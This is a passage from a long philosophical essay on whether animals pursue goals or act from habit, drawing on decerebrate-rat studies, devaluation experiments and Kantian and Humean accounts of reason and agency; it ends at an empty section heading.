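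### Why more frogs would not have helped

Physiologists readily agreed about what a frog can do without its cerebellum, but not about whether its spinal cord is conscious. Klein thinks this is because an experiment can count as evidence of consciousness only if we have already decided which behaviour is a sign of it. We can't test a proposed sign by checking whether it appears when consciousness is present, because we would need another sign to tell us when consciousness is present.

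Both sides could therefore accept every result. People who think that purposive behaviour is a sign of consciousness will say that Pflüger's frog is conscious, while those who don't will say that it is a machine, and will have no better reason to think that consciousness controls an intact frog. The psychologist William James said that one could use the continuity between the spinal cord and the brain to "level up or level down", and he expected the two arguments to keep undermining each other for ever.

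According to Klein, the dispute ended because mechanical explanations of behaviour led to a great deal of successful research. By 1911 the Harvard textbook could state, with hardly any argument, that purposive movements need not be intended. Klein concludes that the two sides were proposing different conventions for doing science, and that neither convention was true or false.

Klein makes a good case that more experiments of this kind would not have settled the matter. The claim that there was no fact to settle is harder to accept, because it seems that the acid either hurts the frog or does not, even if nobody can find out which.

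The stalemate between Huxley and Lewes is also only about whether the frog is conscious. We don't have to decide whether an animal is conscious before asking whether it looks for food, responds to its current needs or learns from the results of its actions.

### Rats without a forebrain

In the 1970s, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren examined some of these abilities in *decerebrate* rats, whose forebrain can no longer exchange signals with the lower brainstem. The lower brainstem therefore has to control the mouth by itself. These rats won't look for food or approach it, so their keepers must feed them through a tube.

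To find out how a decerebrate rat responds to food, Grill and Norgren had to put the food in its mouth. *Oral-Facial Reactivity to Gustatory Stimuli* (Grill, 2014) describes how they released tiny amounts of liquid through a tube at the front of the mouth and studied video of the rat's face frame by frame. Intact and decerebrate rats both responded to sugar with rhythmic tongue movements and then swallowed it. Both responded to quinine, which is very bitter, with movements that got it out of the mouth.

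In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren (1978) next tested whether these responses could change. They gave decerebrate rats the same taste when the rats were full and when they had gone without food. Like intact rats, they rejected it when full and swallowed it when deprived. The experimenters then repeatedly gave the rats a new taste followed by lithium chloride, which made them ill. Intact rats learned to reject the taste, but the decerebrate rats kept swallowing it no less readily than before.

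Grill reports that intact rats respond to sugar exactly as they would to quinine if illness has followed the sugar. The decerebrate rats are more like the imaginary bird that keeps pecking at red pellets after they start to make it ill. Their swallowing depends on the taste, and perhaps on how full they are, but not on what happened after they last swallowed that food.

Decerebrate rats may have failed to learn that a food was bad for them because they couldn't remember its taste for long enough, rather than because they couldn't connect the taste with being ill. An experiment in *Reward comparison in chronic decerebrate rats* (1997) suggests that their memory is limited. Rats received a weak and a strong sugar solution in two-second squirts, half a minute apart. Intact rats always licked more for the strong solution. Decerebrate rats did so only when the two solutions alternated within one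 session, not when they got them on different days. So the lower brainstem can compare a taste with one from half a minute ago, but the experiment gives no evidence that it can compare tastes from one day to the next.

It is also unclear how much hunger affects these rats. Kaplan and colleagues (2000), in *Food deprivation does not potentiate glucose taste reactivity responses*, gave decerebrate rats five solutions, from plain water to 25 per cent glucose, and counted their mouth movements. The rats responded more to sweeter solutions, as intact rats do. But nearly a day without food did not change their responses at any concentration, although it strengthens those of intact rats. Deprivation doesn't make decerebrate rats eat larger meals either.

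This result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from 1978, because the two experiments measured different things. One recorded whether the rats would accept a taste at all, and the other recorded how vigorously they responded to it. One guess is that a full stomach can make the brainstem reject food, but a lack of energy can't make it respond more eagerly. A similar failure occurs with thirst. *Lack of ingestive compensation to osmotic stimuli in chronic decerebrate rats* (1981) reports that such rats don't drink more to make up for dehydration, even when someone puts the water in their mouths.

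Grill and Norgren also compared 12 intact rats, 10 decerebrate rats and 10 *thalamic* rats in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (1978). The thalamic rats had lost everything above and in front of the thalamus, which left them with more of their brains than the decerebrates. The decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom themselves. Yet they often ran, jumped and climbed with good coordination if someone pinched their tails, picked them up or squirted water on their fur. They could still make the movements needed to look for food, but they never used them to look for it.

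### Which signs of a goal survive

Much of what makes behaviour look goal-directed evidently doesn't depend on the higher brain. A spinal frog aims its foot at the irritant from different starting positions and uses another foot if it loses the first, which is what Nagel meant by plasticity and persistence. A frog without cerebral hemispheres can also take a detour that leads away from its destination. People often cite such abilities as evidence that an animal is intelligent.

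The animals can mostly still make the movements, but they don't start looking for anything, and the results of a movement have little lasting effect on what they do next. Hunger drives a normal rat to look for food, whereas in a decerebrate rat it at most changes what happens once food is already in the mouth. The decerebrate rat's failure to learn from illness is particularly relevant to whether it represents goals. If the rat represented the result of eating a food, and that representation guided its swallowing, the swallowing should change when the result turned out to be nausea. Intact rats adjust in this way, and devaluation tests rely on this.

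We should be careful about concluding that the missing parts normally do these jobs. Lewes pointed out that animals stop breathing when they lose the medulla, but nobody would call the medulla the organ of breathing, since breathing also takes lungs and blood. An operation can also disturb the parts it leaves in place. The thalamic rats groomed themselves too clumsily to do much good, while the decerebrate rats kept their fur in order even though they had less brain left. The thalamic rats also rejected every taste, including sugar. If Grill and Norgren had tested only thalamic rats, they might have concluded that a rat can't accept sugar or groom itself properly without the rest of its forebrain.

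Even so, the losses are a problem for the second premise of Lewes's dilemma, at least if we apply it to goals. Looking for food and learning to refuse harmful food are outward signs that an animal has a goal, and the decerebrate rat shows neither. We can accept these signs as evidence of goals in a normal rat without having to attribute goals to a decerebrate rat.

The operations also do not separate impulse from reason. A normal rat looks for food and learns to avoid poisoned bait, yet Aquinas would have said that it had no reason. So the decerebrate rat must have lost something more basic than the higher faculties.

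## Experiments that separate goals from habits

A normal rat that searches for food may have food as its goal. But perhaps familiar sights and smells just set off movements that usually lead to food, and the rat expects nothing from them. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to tell the difference. They would count an animal's behaviour as intentional action only if it rests on two states:

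1. The animal believes that the behaviour causes a certain outcome.
2. The animal desires that outcome.

The belief and the desire must also combine rationally to produce the behaviour, and Heyes and Dickinson (1995) insisted in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that experiments are needed to show that they do. Behaviour can be "intentional" in this sense without an "intention", because a rat could meet both conditions without committing itself to a plan.

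Any single action fits many combinations of belief and desire, so experimenters can't tell which combination is behind it just by watching the animal. Instead, they change one thing at a time. If a rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings food, it should press less when pressing no longer affects whether it gets food, and also when it no longer wants the food.

### Changing what an action achieves

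A hungry chick that walks up to its food seems to be acting on a belief that walking there will get it fed. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 chicks, a few days old, in a runway where that belief was false for half of them. He first taught all the chicks to eat from a cup. For that half, he then made the cup move in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so it receded when the chick approached, and the chick had to walk away to get the food. A chick that stood 10 cm from the cup and walked 10 cm directly away would meet it, because the cup would follow by 20 cm.

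The other chicks could reach the cup by walking towards it for longer than usual, because it moved away only half as far as they walked. They succeeded on 94 per cent of trials when everything they could see moved with the cup, and on 99 per cent when the cup moved alone. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on 22 and 35 per cent of trials in the same two conditions. They had ten trials a day for ten days, and some chased the cup so fast that they fell over. When Hershberger switched off the machinery, nearly every chick walked straight to the food.

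If the chicks approached the cup because they believed that doing so would get them food, a hundred trials should have given them plenty of reason to stop. Heyes and Dickinson therefore thought that approaching food fails the test for belief. The chicks seem to have been drawn forward by the sight of the cup, which had always been paired with food, regardless of whether approaching it worked.

But failing at a task like this doesn't prove that the belief is missing. People who reverse a car with a trailer often turn the wheel the wrong way, even though they know which way to turn it. Some of the chicks also seem to have learned what to do. When only the cup moved, nearly all of them learned at some point to go to a piece of shiny tape that marked the meeting place, turn round and eat. Then they began to turn too early, saw the cup in front of them and chased it away again.

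One chick whose whole surroundings moved did much better than the others, failing on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It stepped sideways with its head up, as though looking over the cup, until it was level with the tape. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did. This chick had apparently learned which movements led to food, but the sight of the cup could still override what it had learned.

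Hershberger thought that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and that its legs automatically do whatever normally produces that sight. Reversing the effect of its steps is like rewiring a torpedo so that every correction takes it further off course. On this account, the chick has an end of its own but no control over the means. The chase fits this description equally well as that of Heyes and Dickinson, who would still not call the chick's walking intentional action because the chick has no belief about what walking achieves.

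Pressing a lever is a better candidate for intentional action, because rats have no inborn tendency to press levers when they see food. To find out whether rats connect the press with the food, experimenters can break the link between them. The usual measure of the link, set out in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, is

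ΔP = P(food if the animal presses) − P(food if it does not)

Suppose a rat gets food 60 per cent of the time when it presses and never when it waits, so ΔP is 0.6. If the experimenter then also gives food 60 per cent of the time when the rat waits, ΔP falls to zero, even though food follows a press as often as before. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a 2013 review, animals press less after such a change.

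Free food might make an animal less keen to work in general. Experimenters can check this by using two rewards, as in the marmoset study *Controlling one's world* (2021). The monkeys learned two actions, each of which earned a different juice. They cut back more on an action when the juice it earned was also given free than when the other juice was. This suggests that they had connected each action with the juice it earned, though a monkey that gets a lot of one juice may also tire of it.

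### Changing what the result is worth

The devaluation test comes from Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, which appeared in 1981. The experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that came whatever they did.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters repeatedly made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they went off it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food.
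3. The rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

The rats that had come to dislike the food the lever used to deliver pressed it less than the other rats did. The other rats had been ill too, so a general reluctance to eat or move can't explain the difference. No rat had ever become ill as a result of pressing the lever, either. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad.

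Two formulas show why the test works, and why the lever has to be empty. Suppose that a press yields a pellet half the time, and a pellet is worth 1 to the rat. A planner works out the value of pressing afresh each time:

value = probability of outcome × current worth of outcome

For the planner, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A habit needs only a stored number, Q, which changes when the rat presses and something comes of it or doesn't:

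Q(new) = Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the worth of what the latest press yielded, and a sets how fast Q changes. After enough presses, Q will hover around 0.5, the average worth across presses that yielded a pellet and presses that didn't. At this stage the planner and the habit assign pressing the same value, so nobody could tell which was controlling the rat.

Now illness makes the pellet worth −1. The planner's value drops to 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 before the rat presses the lever again. The stored value is still 0.5, because the rat became ill after eating, not after pressing. If a is 0.1, one unrewarded press lowers it to 0.5 + 0.1(0 − 0.5) = 0.45, and ten lower it to about 0.17. A rat with only the habit would therefore keep pressing for a while.

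If the lever still delivered pellets, the first nasty one would lower Q from 0.5 to 0.35, and after many more presses Q would settle near −0.5. Even a rat that had no expectation about what the lever delivers would then stop pressing, because pressing had turned out badly. The experimenters therefore test the rat without pellets, to see how it uses what it already knows.

The planner has to represent its goal, because it must work out the value of a pellet that isn't there. The stored number records how good pressing has been, not anything about pellets, sugar or food. An agent that acts on that number is like the robot that shoots blue things, whereas the planner is more like the robot that shoots because its map predicts less blue.

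The result also counts against Aquinas's claim that animals never act on the thought that a movement will gain them something. Adams and Dickinson's rats had no instinct for levers, and they pressed less when the food it earned them lost its appeal. That is good evidence that they knew what pressing would get them. It doesn't show that they could think of food as one good among others, which Aquinas also required.

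### How an action becomes a habit

In a 1982 study, Christopher Adams found that the same action can become independent of its result. He devalued the pellets after some rats had made 100 rewarded presses and others had made 500. The rats that had made 100 then pressed less, but those that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets.

The usual explanation is that both kinds of control operate in the same rat, and that repetition gradually strengthens the habit. Relying on habit is often efficient and causes problems only when circumstances change. Someone who has locked the front door every morning for ten years gains nothing from working out each time what the key is for.

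Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat may lose the belief that pellets depend on pressing because its rate of pressing has become steady, rather than because of the amount of training. A rat that always presses at a high rate no longer finds out what happens when it presses less, so its experience is consistent with pellets arriving whether or not it presses.

The way animals earn rewards offers some support for this. If a rat gets a pellet for every ten presses, pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. If a new pellet instead becomes available about every ten seconds, a rat that presses once a second gets nearly six a minute, and pressing five times a second hardly improves on that. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) note in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that animals trained with timed rewards are less sensitive to devaluation.

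Even a briefly trained rat doesn't stop pressing altogether. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson recalling in 2016 that some presses in the original experiments seemed "impervious to outcome devaluation". He suspected that these were already habitual. If he was right, a rat that has halved its pressing may still be making the remaining presses out of habit, so we shouldn't classify lever pressing in general, or even one rat's pressing, as simply an action or a habit.

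### Finding out what one wants

The planner's formula uses the *current* worth of the outcome, but hunger often doesn't set that worth directly. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine taught rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food they had never tasted. He then made some of them hungry and tested them all with a lever that no longer delivered food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the rats that weren't hungry. But rats that had already eaten this food while hungry did adjust their pressing to its higher value.

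It seems that a rat must eat a food while hungry to learn that the food is better then. Dickinson and Balleine called this *incentive learning*. Thirst works similarly. Heyes and Dickinson report that rats that go from hungry to thirsty change how they work for a sugar solution only if they have drunk it while thirsty.

Aversions sometimes have to be discovered in the same way. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) describes a rat that becomes ill after drinking sugar solution and then doesn't encounter it again for a while. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses as hard as a rat that still likes the solution. Once some arrives, it won't go near the solution and stops pressing. Similarly, someone who got food poisoning from a prawn curry may order it again a month later and discover only when they smell it that they can't face eating it.

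This is compatible with Adams and Dickinson's result, even though their rats pressed less before the lever had delivered anything. Those rats became ill several times, so they had encountered the food again between illnesses and had a chance to learn that they no longer liked it.

Butterfill thinks the rat presses at first because it still wants the solution and doesn't know that it is now averse to it. The vigorous pressing alone doesn't show this, because the illness would also leave a stored habit value unchanged. The sudden stop is better evidence, but a habit that changed quickly enough might also produce it. Balleine's experiment is more convincing, because the hungry rats had tasted the food beforehand and the lever delivered no food during the test, so nothing that happened at the lever could have taught them to press more.

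So the value in the planner's formula is the value the rat has learned to expect. This complicates Reid's account of how hunger acquires an object. Balleine's rats had been eating all their lives, yet hunger didn't make them work harder for a particular new food until they had tried it while hungry. Apparently, a drive can make food more valuable to an animal before the animal's goals reflect the change.

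### Do the criteria ask too much?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that nobody can test a belief by itself. If a rat doesn't change its behaviour when it should, perhaps it lacks the belief, or perhaps the experimenter has misjudged what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson answered that they had never claimed otherwise, and had themselves used the thirsty rats as an example. Someone who didn't know about incentive learning would expect thirst to change the pressing, see no change, and wrongly conclude that it wasn't intentional.

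They defended their tests as useful evidence, not as proof. They also thought that anyone who attributes beliefs to animals must say under what conditions they would stop. Otherwise, we could just as easily use beliefs to explain why a sunflower turns to the light.

Allen and Bekoff had a more specific complaint about Hershberger's chicks. The chicks got to the food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might have been enough to maintain a belief that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with an experiment on pigeons. A pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and so it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The following cycle resulted:

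1. The pigeon pecks, so no food comes.
2. The signal stops predicting food, and the pigeon loses interest in it.
3. The pigeon no longer pecks, so the signal predicts food again.
4. The pigeon starts to peck again.

One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Food that came when it wasn't pecking restored the pecking. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, those trials should have weakened the belief. This is a strong reply about pigeons, and a similar one applies to the chicks. A chick in the looking-glass runway reached the cup only after moving away from it, so its successes gave it little evidence that approaching worked.

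Allen and Bekoff also doubted that mental states must affect behaviour through beliefs about what an act will cause. A bee might have a map of its surroundings, and a predator might have an image of its prey. Heyes and Dickinson asked how we could know that the map was about anything *for the bee* unless the bee acted sensibly given what was on it. Usually getting home isn't enough evidence, because evolution fits inherited reactions to an animal's normal surroundings, and a reaction that involves no map could look just as sensible there. We have to put the animal somewhere unusual to tell the difference.

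That is a good answer to the charge that strange experiments ignore how animals naturally live. But strange conditions also give an animal more ways to fail. A person wearing goggles that turn everything upside down will knock over a glass of water even though they know what a glass is. So passing one of these tests is much better evidence that an animal has a belief than failing is that it lacks one.

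In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) argues that researchers should treat definitions of intentionality as starting points that experiments may revise. Chemists studied gold by its colour, weight and hardness long before they understood atoms, and if they had defined gold by those properties, they would have prejudged what it was.

One of Allen's suggestions is to look for animals that can doubt their own senses. Low-ranking male vervet monkeys are gentler with an infant when they can see its mother watching through a window. In one set of observations, the mother sat behind a one-way mirror, where the males couldn't see her, and her later aggression towards them depended on what she had seen. After a few such experiences, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than they spent with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the males could tell the difference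 between seeming unwatched and being unwatched.

This case is fairly close to Heyes and Dickinson's approach. We naturally credit the males with a thought about being watched partly because we assume they want to avoid an attack. An experimenter could vary that motive, perhaps by letting the males learn that a particular mother never gets out of her enclosure. If they then ignored her mirror but kept inspecting the others, it would be harder to dismiss their interest as curiosity about shiny surfaces.

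### Damage that removes one kind of control

Some of the best evidence that goals and habits involve different mechanisms comes from rats with brain damage. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau reported in 2003 that damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, left rats insensitive to devaluation even after little training. Rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex still adjusted their pressing after extensive training, when other rats no longer did.

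Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton, Bernard Balleine and others found a similar division in the striatum, which lies deeper in the forebrain. Rats with damage to the part nearer the middle, the dorsomedial striatum, kept working for a food they no longer wanted. Rats with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, still worked less for a devalued food after training that normally produces habits.

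Rats with any of these injuries can still learn to press a lever for food, so learning to press it is weak evidence that a rat has a goal. Because decerebrate rats have lost the use of all these regions, it isn't surprising that they don't seek food.

Knowing what an action achieves and knowing what the result is worth may also depend on partly different brain regions. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, cite studies of rats with damage to structures around the hippocampus. These rats didn't adjust their pressing when the experimenters broke the link between pressing and food, but they still pressed less for a food they no longer wanted. Damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens has nearly the reverse effect. When one of two foods loses its value, rats with this damage press less for both, though they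 can still learn which lever earns which food. So a rat's ability to pursue a goal probably depends on more than one faculty, and damage can impair one while sparing another.

Brain scans suggest a comparable division in people. According to de Wit and colleagues, people do better on a devaluation task if they have stronger connections between the caudate, part of the striatum, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They do worse if they have stronger connections between another part of the striatum, the posterior putamen, and the premotor cortex. These are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the effects of damage in rats.

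### Trying to give people habits

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that extended training made people insensitive to devaluation, an effect previously reported in rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

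De Wit and colleagues tried to produce this effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. The last two closely copied Tricomi's.

| What people did | Number of people | Less and more training | How one outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | They removed one earpiece |
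| Pressed a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | They announced that some coins now cost points |
| Pressed a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Pressed a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 16 or 96 blocks of 20 seconds | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

None of the experiments showed that more training made people more habitual. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74 per cent on average, and to the other signal by only 2 per cent. In the noise experiment, people given 48 trials per signal looked slightly less flexible than those given 4, but those given 96 did not. In the Fritos experiment, the results were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did.

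People do seem to form habits, as when someone drives to their old office on the first day of a new job. A few days in a laboratory may be too short to form one, and taking an electrode off someone's wrist is likely to make them think about what they are doing. Even so, Adams's rats stopped adjusting after 500 rewarded presses, while people who had pressed a key thousands of times still adjusted.

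Molinero and colleagues used the other kind of test in three more experiments. In the first, 50 students pressed keys for coins over three days. They had 24 two-minute blocks of training with one shape on the screen and 6 with another. Pressing brought coins 60 per cent of the time and waiting brought none. Then, without warning, waiting began to bring coins 90 per cent of the time while pressing stayed at 60 per cent, so ΔP fell from 0.6 to −0.3.

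Before the change, the students pressed on about nine in ten opportunities. Afterwards they pressed 38 per cent of the time for the shape they had practised more and 36 per cent for the one they had practised less. The other two experiments found no effect of extra training either.

These results are further evidence that people stay flexible, but they don't show that people were planning. The students still received coins during the test, so they could learn from them. A system that stored one number for pressing and another for waiting could do the same. Once pressing earned 0.6 and waiting earned 0.9, it would update its numbers and soon switch to waiting. The devaluation test avoids this problem because it gives people nothing new to learn from.

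Some of the earlier evidence for human habits is also in doubt. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that in tasks where people had seemed to respond out of habit, other tests showed that they knew about the outcomes and could have been acting on that knowledge. Someone who fails a devaluation test may have a strong habit, but they may also have planned badly or misunderstood the instructions.

The same uncertainty affects research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people repeat actions that they often recognise as pointless. Patients tend to do badly on devaluation tests, and researchers have often taken this as a sign of unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think their own failures point instead to weaker goal-directed control in these patients. If training hardly affects how people do on these tests, a poor result probably doesn't measure the strength of a habit.

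Molinero and colleagues describe a study by Vaghi and colleagues in which patients had to notice that pressing a key no longer made much difference. The patients understood the relation between pressing and reward as well as healthy people did, but they pressed more often than healthy people when the link was weak. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, these extra presses don't look like intentional actions, even though the patients could have explained why there was little point in pressing.

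## What reason adds to action

A patient who keeps pressing a key while knowing that it does little good can still ask whether to stop, which a rat pressing a lever presumably can't do. Many philosophers think that a creature without this ability does not pursue its ends rationally, even if it is clever at getting what it wants.

Suppose Ruth is working late and has missed dinner. In the office fridge she finds a sandwich with her colleague Tom's name on it. She is very hungry, and nobody else is in the building. A hungry dog would simply eat the sandwich. Ruth might eat it too, but on this view she would be doing something that the dog can't do. The argument goes like this:

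1. To pursue an end rationally is to take something as a reason for pursuing it.
2. To take something as a reason, an agent must be able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to follow it.
3. A creature driven only by impulses can't step back from them.
4. So such a creature is led to its ends and does not pursue them rationally.

### Kant and Korsgaard

The best-known description of stepping back comes from Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary philosopher who builds on Kant. She imagines having a powerful impulse to act and turning her attention to it. "Now the impulse doesn't dominate me and now I have a problem", she writes, in a passage that Pendlebury (2025) examines in *The Kantian's Desire*. The problem is whether to act, and Korsgaard thinks a reflective mind needs a reason to settle it, because noticing the desire isn't enough. So although hunger is enough to send the dog to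 the sandwich, Ruth still has to decide whether her hunger gives her a reason to eat.

Korsgaard grants that other animals act, rather than merely being pushed around by impulses like hunger, and that their instincts supply the principles they act on. A dog's instincts determine that it will eat food and avoid danger. Ruth's instincts don't determine whether she will eat what she finds or leave other people's food alone, so she has to adopt one of these principles for herself.

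This concession makes the argument's conclusion more modest. Korsgaard's dog acts for itself when it eats, so it isn't "led to its ends" in the way an archer directs Aquinas's arrow. But the dog can't ask whether the principle it acts on is a good one.

Kant connects hunger and reason more closely than the image of stepping back suggests. Pendlebury explains that, for Kant, any finite rational being, one that has needs and can go wrong, necessarily has its own happiness as an end. Happiness is roughly the satisfaction of one's inclinations as a system over a whole life, which Pendlebury calls a "big end with little ends in it". Ruth's hunger therefore matters to her deliberation from the start, but she still has to consider whether eating the sandwich fits her other ends, such as staying friends with Tom and not being ill tomorrow.

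Kant thought the moral law also limits which ends Ruth may adopt. A good agent checks whether everyone could act on her principle as a law. If Ruth is a bad agent, she checks only whether eating the sandwich fits into her own happiness, but she still differs from the dog because she has made eating it part of her idea of a happy life. On this account, she can steal the sandwich and still be using reason, though wrongly.

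Kant also holds that people have happiness as an end by nature, without choosing it. According to Pendlebury, Korsgaard disagrees because she thinks an end has no claim on us unless a principle of reason assigns it. Her view is more vulnerable than Kant's to the objection that reason can't assign ends at all.

### If reason sets no ends

David Hume made that objection. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, sums up Hume's position as the view that reason finds out what is true and false but is no source of motivation. It can work out how to satisfy desires, but it can't say what to desire. Watson explains the view with decision theory, and we can do the same for Ruth. Suppose that eating is worth 10 to her, being caught with Tom's sandwich would cost her 40, and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent:

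value of taking the sandwich = 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6

If she walks to a shop instead, she gets the same relief, minus 3 for the trouble, for a total of 7, so she goes to the shop. If the chance of being caught fell to 5 per cent, taking the sandwich would be worth 8, and she would take it.

In Hume's view, Ruth uses reason to estimate the chances and do the arithmetic, but the 10, the 40 and the 3 come from her desires. In the rival view, which Watson traces to Plato, she also uses reason to judge what those numbers should be. She might decide that Tom's loss counts against taking the sandwich even if she is certain she won't be caught.

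If Hume is right, when Ruth steps back from her hunger she is only comparing it with her other desires. A dog that wants the sandwich but fears a scolding has competing desires too. Ruth can consider more of them and see further ahead, but that is a difference of degree. Adams and Dickinson's rats seemed to combine knowledge of what a lever did with what the food was now worth, which is a little of what Hume left for reason to do.

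Watson replies that people can want things that they don't value at all. His example is a woman with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She places no value on drowning the baby, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Similarly, a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work sees no value in satisfying them, whereas someone who chooses celibacy as the better life can admit that he is giving up something of value.

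A follower of Hume could answer that the mother's love for her child is also a passion, and a far more lasting one than the urge. That would explain her horror without giving reason any power to set ends. But Watson's examples show that we can't measure what someone values just by the strength of her desires. Hume's followers still have to explain how valuing something differs from strongly desiring it, perhaps by saying that values are the desires people keep when they are calm.

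For Watson, appetite need not conflict with reason, because it can add to the value of what we do. Hunger arises regardless of what a person judges to be good, but much of the value of dinner depends on being hungry. Someone who never felt hungry and lived on tasteless capsules would miss something worth having.

Restraint does not show that a person is guided by reason either. Watson points out that upbringing can produce aversions that are as independent of a person's judgement as hunger is. If Ruth's parents punished her for taking food, she might still feel unable to touch the sandwich after Tom had texted her to say she could have it, and so leave it on impulse.

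### Reasons without reflection

Even if reason sets ends, having a reason may not require stepping back. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can have reasons of its own without being able to think about them. Suppose a dog smells a sandwich on a high shelf. It jumps, then climbs on a chair, then pulls at the cloth under the plate. It tries several means to one end, and it could use the same chair for another end, such as looking out of the window. What it does depends on what it is after as well as what it perceives. Hurley thinks this kind of flexibility makes the reason the dog's own, as long as the dog can also make mistakes.

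An animal that acts for reasons doesn't have to be equally flexible about everything. Hurley imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, and works out that A dominates C. The same monkey might know that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B more than C, yet be unable to work out that A has more than C. It would have reasons in social life that it couldn't carry over to looking for food. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality". The monkey is hypothetical, but she also cites evidence that people are much better at spotting a broken rule when breaking it means cheating someone.

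Rats can adjust one part of a task to a change in their tastes while continuing another part as before. After illness has put them off sugar, they may keep pressing a lever for it, but they immediately become less willing to approach the place where it arrives.

The requirement that an animal can make mistakes is harder to meet. A thermostat varies its output to reach a target, but Hurley doubts that its dispositions alone make a wrong temperature its *mistake* rather than the pursuit of a different target. She thinks animals can make mistakes because they control their behaviour in more complex ways, perhaps including trying out actions in simulation, and because evolution has given their abilities functions that those abilities can fail to perform. The second reason would be hard to apply to the copied cat, which has no ancestors. Hurley admits that her case isn't conclusive, but adds that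 philosophers have just as much trouble saying what makes a person mistaken about one rule rather than correct about another.

Korsgaard could accept the facts about the dog and reply that it responds to a reason without *taking* it as one. It changes its means, but it never asks whether to want the sandwich. This describes the dog fairly, but it also describes a lot of human behaviour. When Ruth eats her own lunch at noon, she doesn't normally step back from her hunger first. So Korsgaard can require only that Ruth be *able* to step back.

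It isn't obvious what an unused ability adds to Ruth's lunch. The best answer is that it makes her eating depend on more things, since she would have stopped if she had noticed Tom's name on the wrapper. A dog may also stop if Tom walks in, but Ruth can stop because the sandwich is Tom's, even when she knows he will never find out. The considerations that can affect what they do therefore differ greatly, but it is less clear that this means Ruth has reasons and the dog has none.

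### Guidance by the whole animal

An animal without reasons might still act. In a 1978 essay, Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move the same way because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is doing something. In lines collected in *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, he says the same contrast exists in people, between acting and having something happen to them. For example, Ruth acts when she reaches for the sandwich, but not when her stomach rumbles at the sight of it.

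Frankfurt thought a movement is an action when the creature *guides* it. If a spider can do that, guidance doesn't require reflection, and probably doesn't require intentions either. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) similarly describes primitive agency as behaviour that comes from an organism's central capacities, so that we can credit it to the whole organism and not just to a part. On his account, the organism need not represent a goal.

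The weak point in Burge's account is the word "central". Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, considers whether it could mean control by a cell's nucleus or by a central nervous system, and concludes that no evidence could refute the account, which makes it trivial. The worry is reasonable, because "central" explains nothing if our only sign that behaviour comes from the centre is that it looks like something the whole animal does. Pollon proposes the more testable idea that simple organisms act when they move towards the best overall place for them, given several features of their surroundings that may pull them in different directions.

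Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* gives "central" a more definite meaning, at least for primates. A macaque looking for berries guides its attention from place to place, but a spider that suddenly appears captures it. Buehler argues that a central executive system, which keeps a task in memory, holds back distractions and switches between tasks, is in control only during the search. Similarly, Ruth guides her eyes along the shelves when she looks for something of her own, but not when a bright wrapper catches her eye. Buehler only conjectures that some central structure does a similar job in every agent, so the account of the spider is still mostly a guess.

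Steward (2009) argues in *Animal Agency* that even our concept of an agent doesn't depend on the concept of belief. In an experiment by Gergely and colleagues, twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the obstacle was removed, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, as though the pointless jump surprised them. Infants of that age apparently expect efficient pursuit of a goal before they understand that others have beliefs. The experiment is good evidence about our concept of an agent, but weaker evidence about which things are agents, since the circles had no goals.

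### Wantons and addicts

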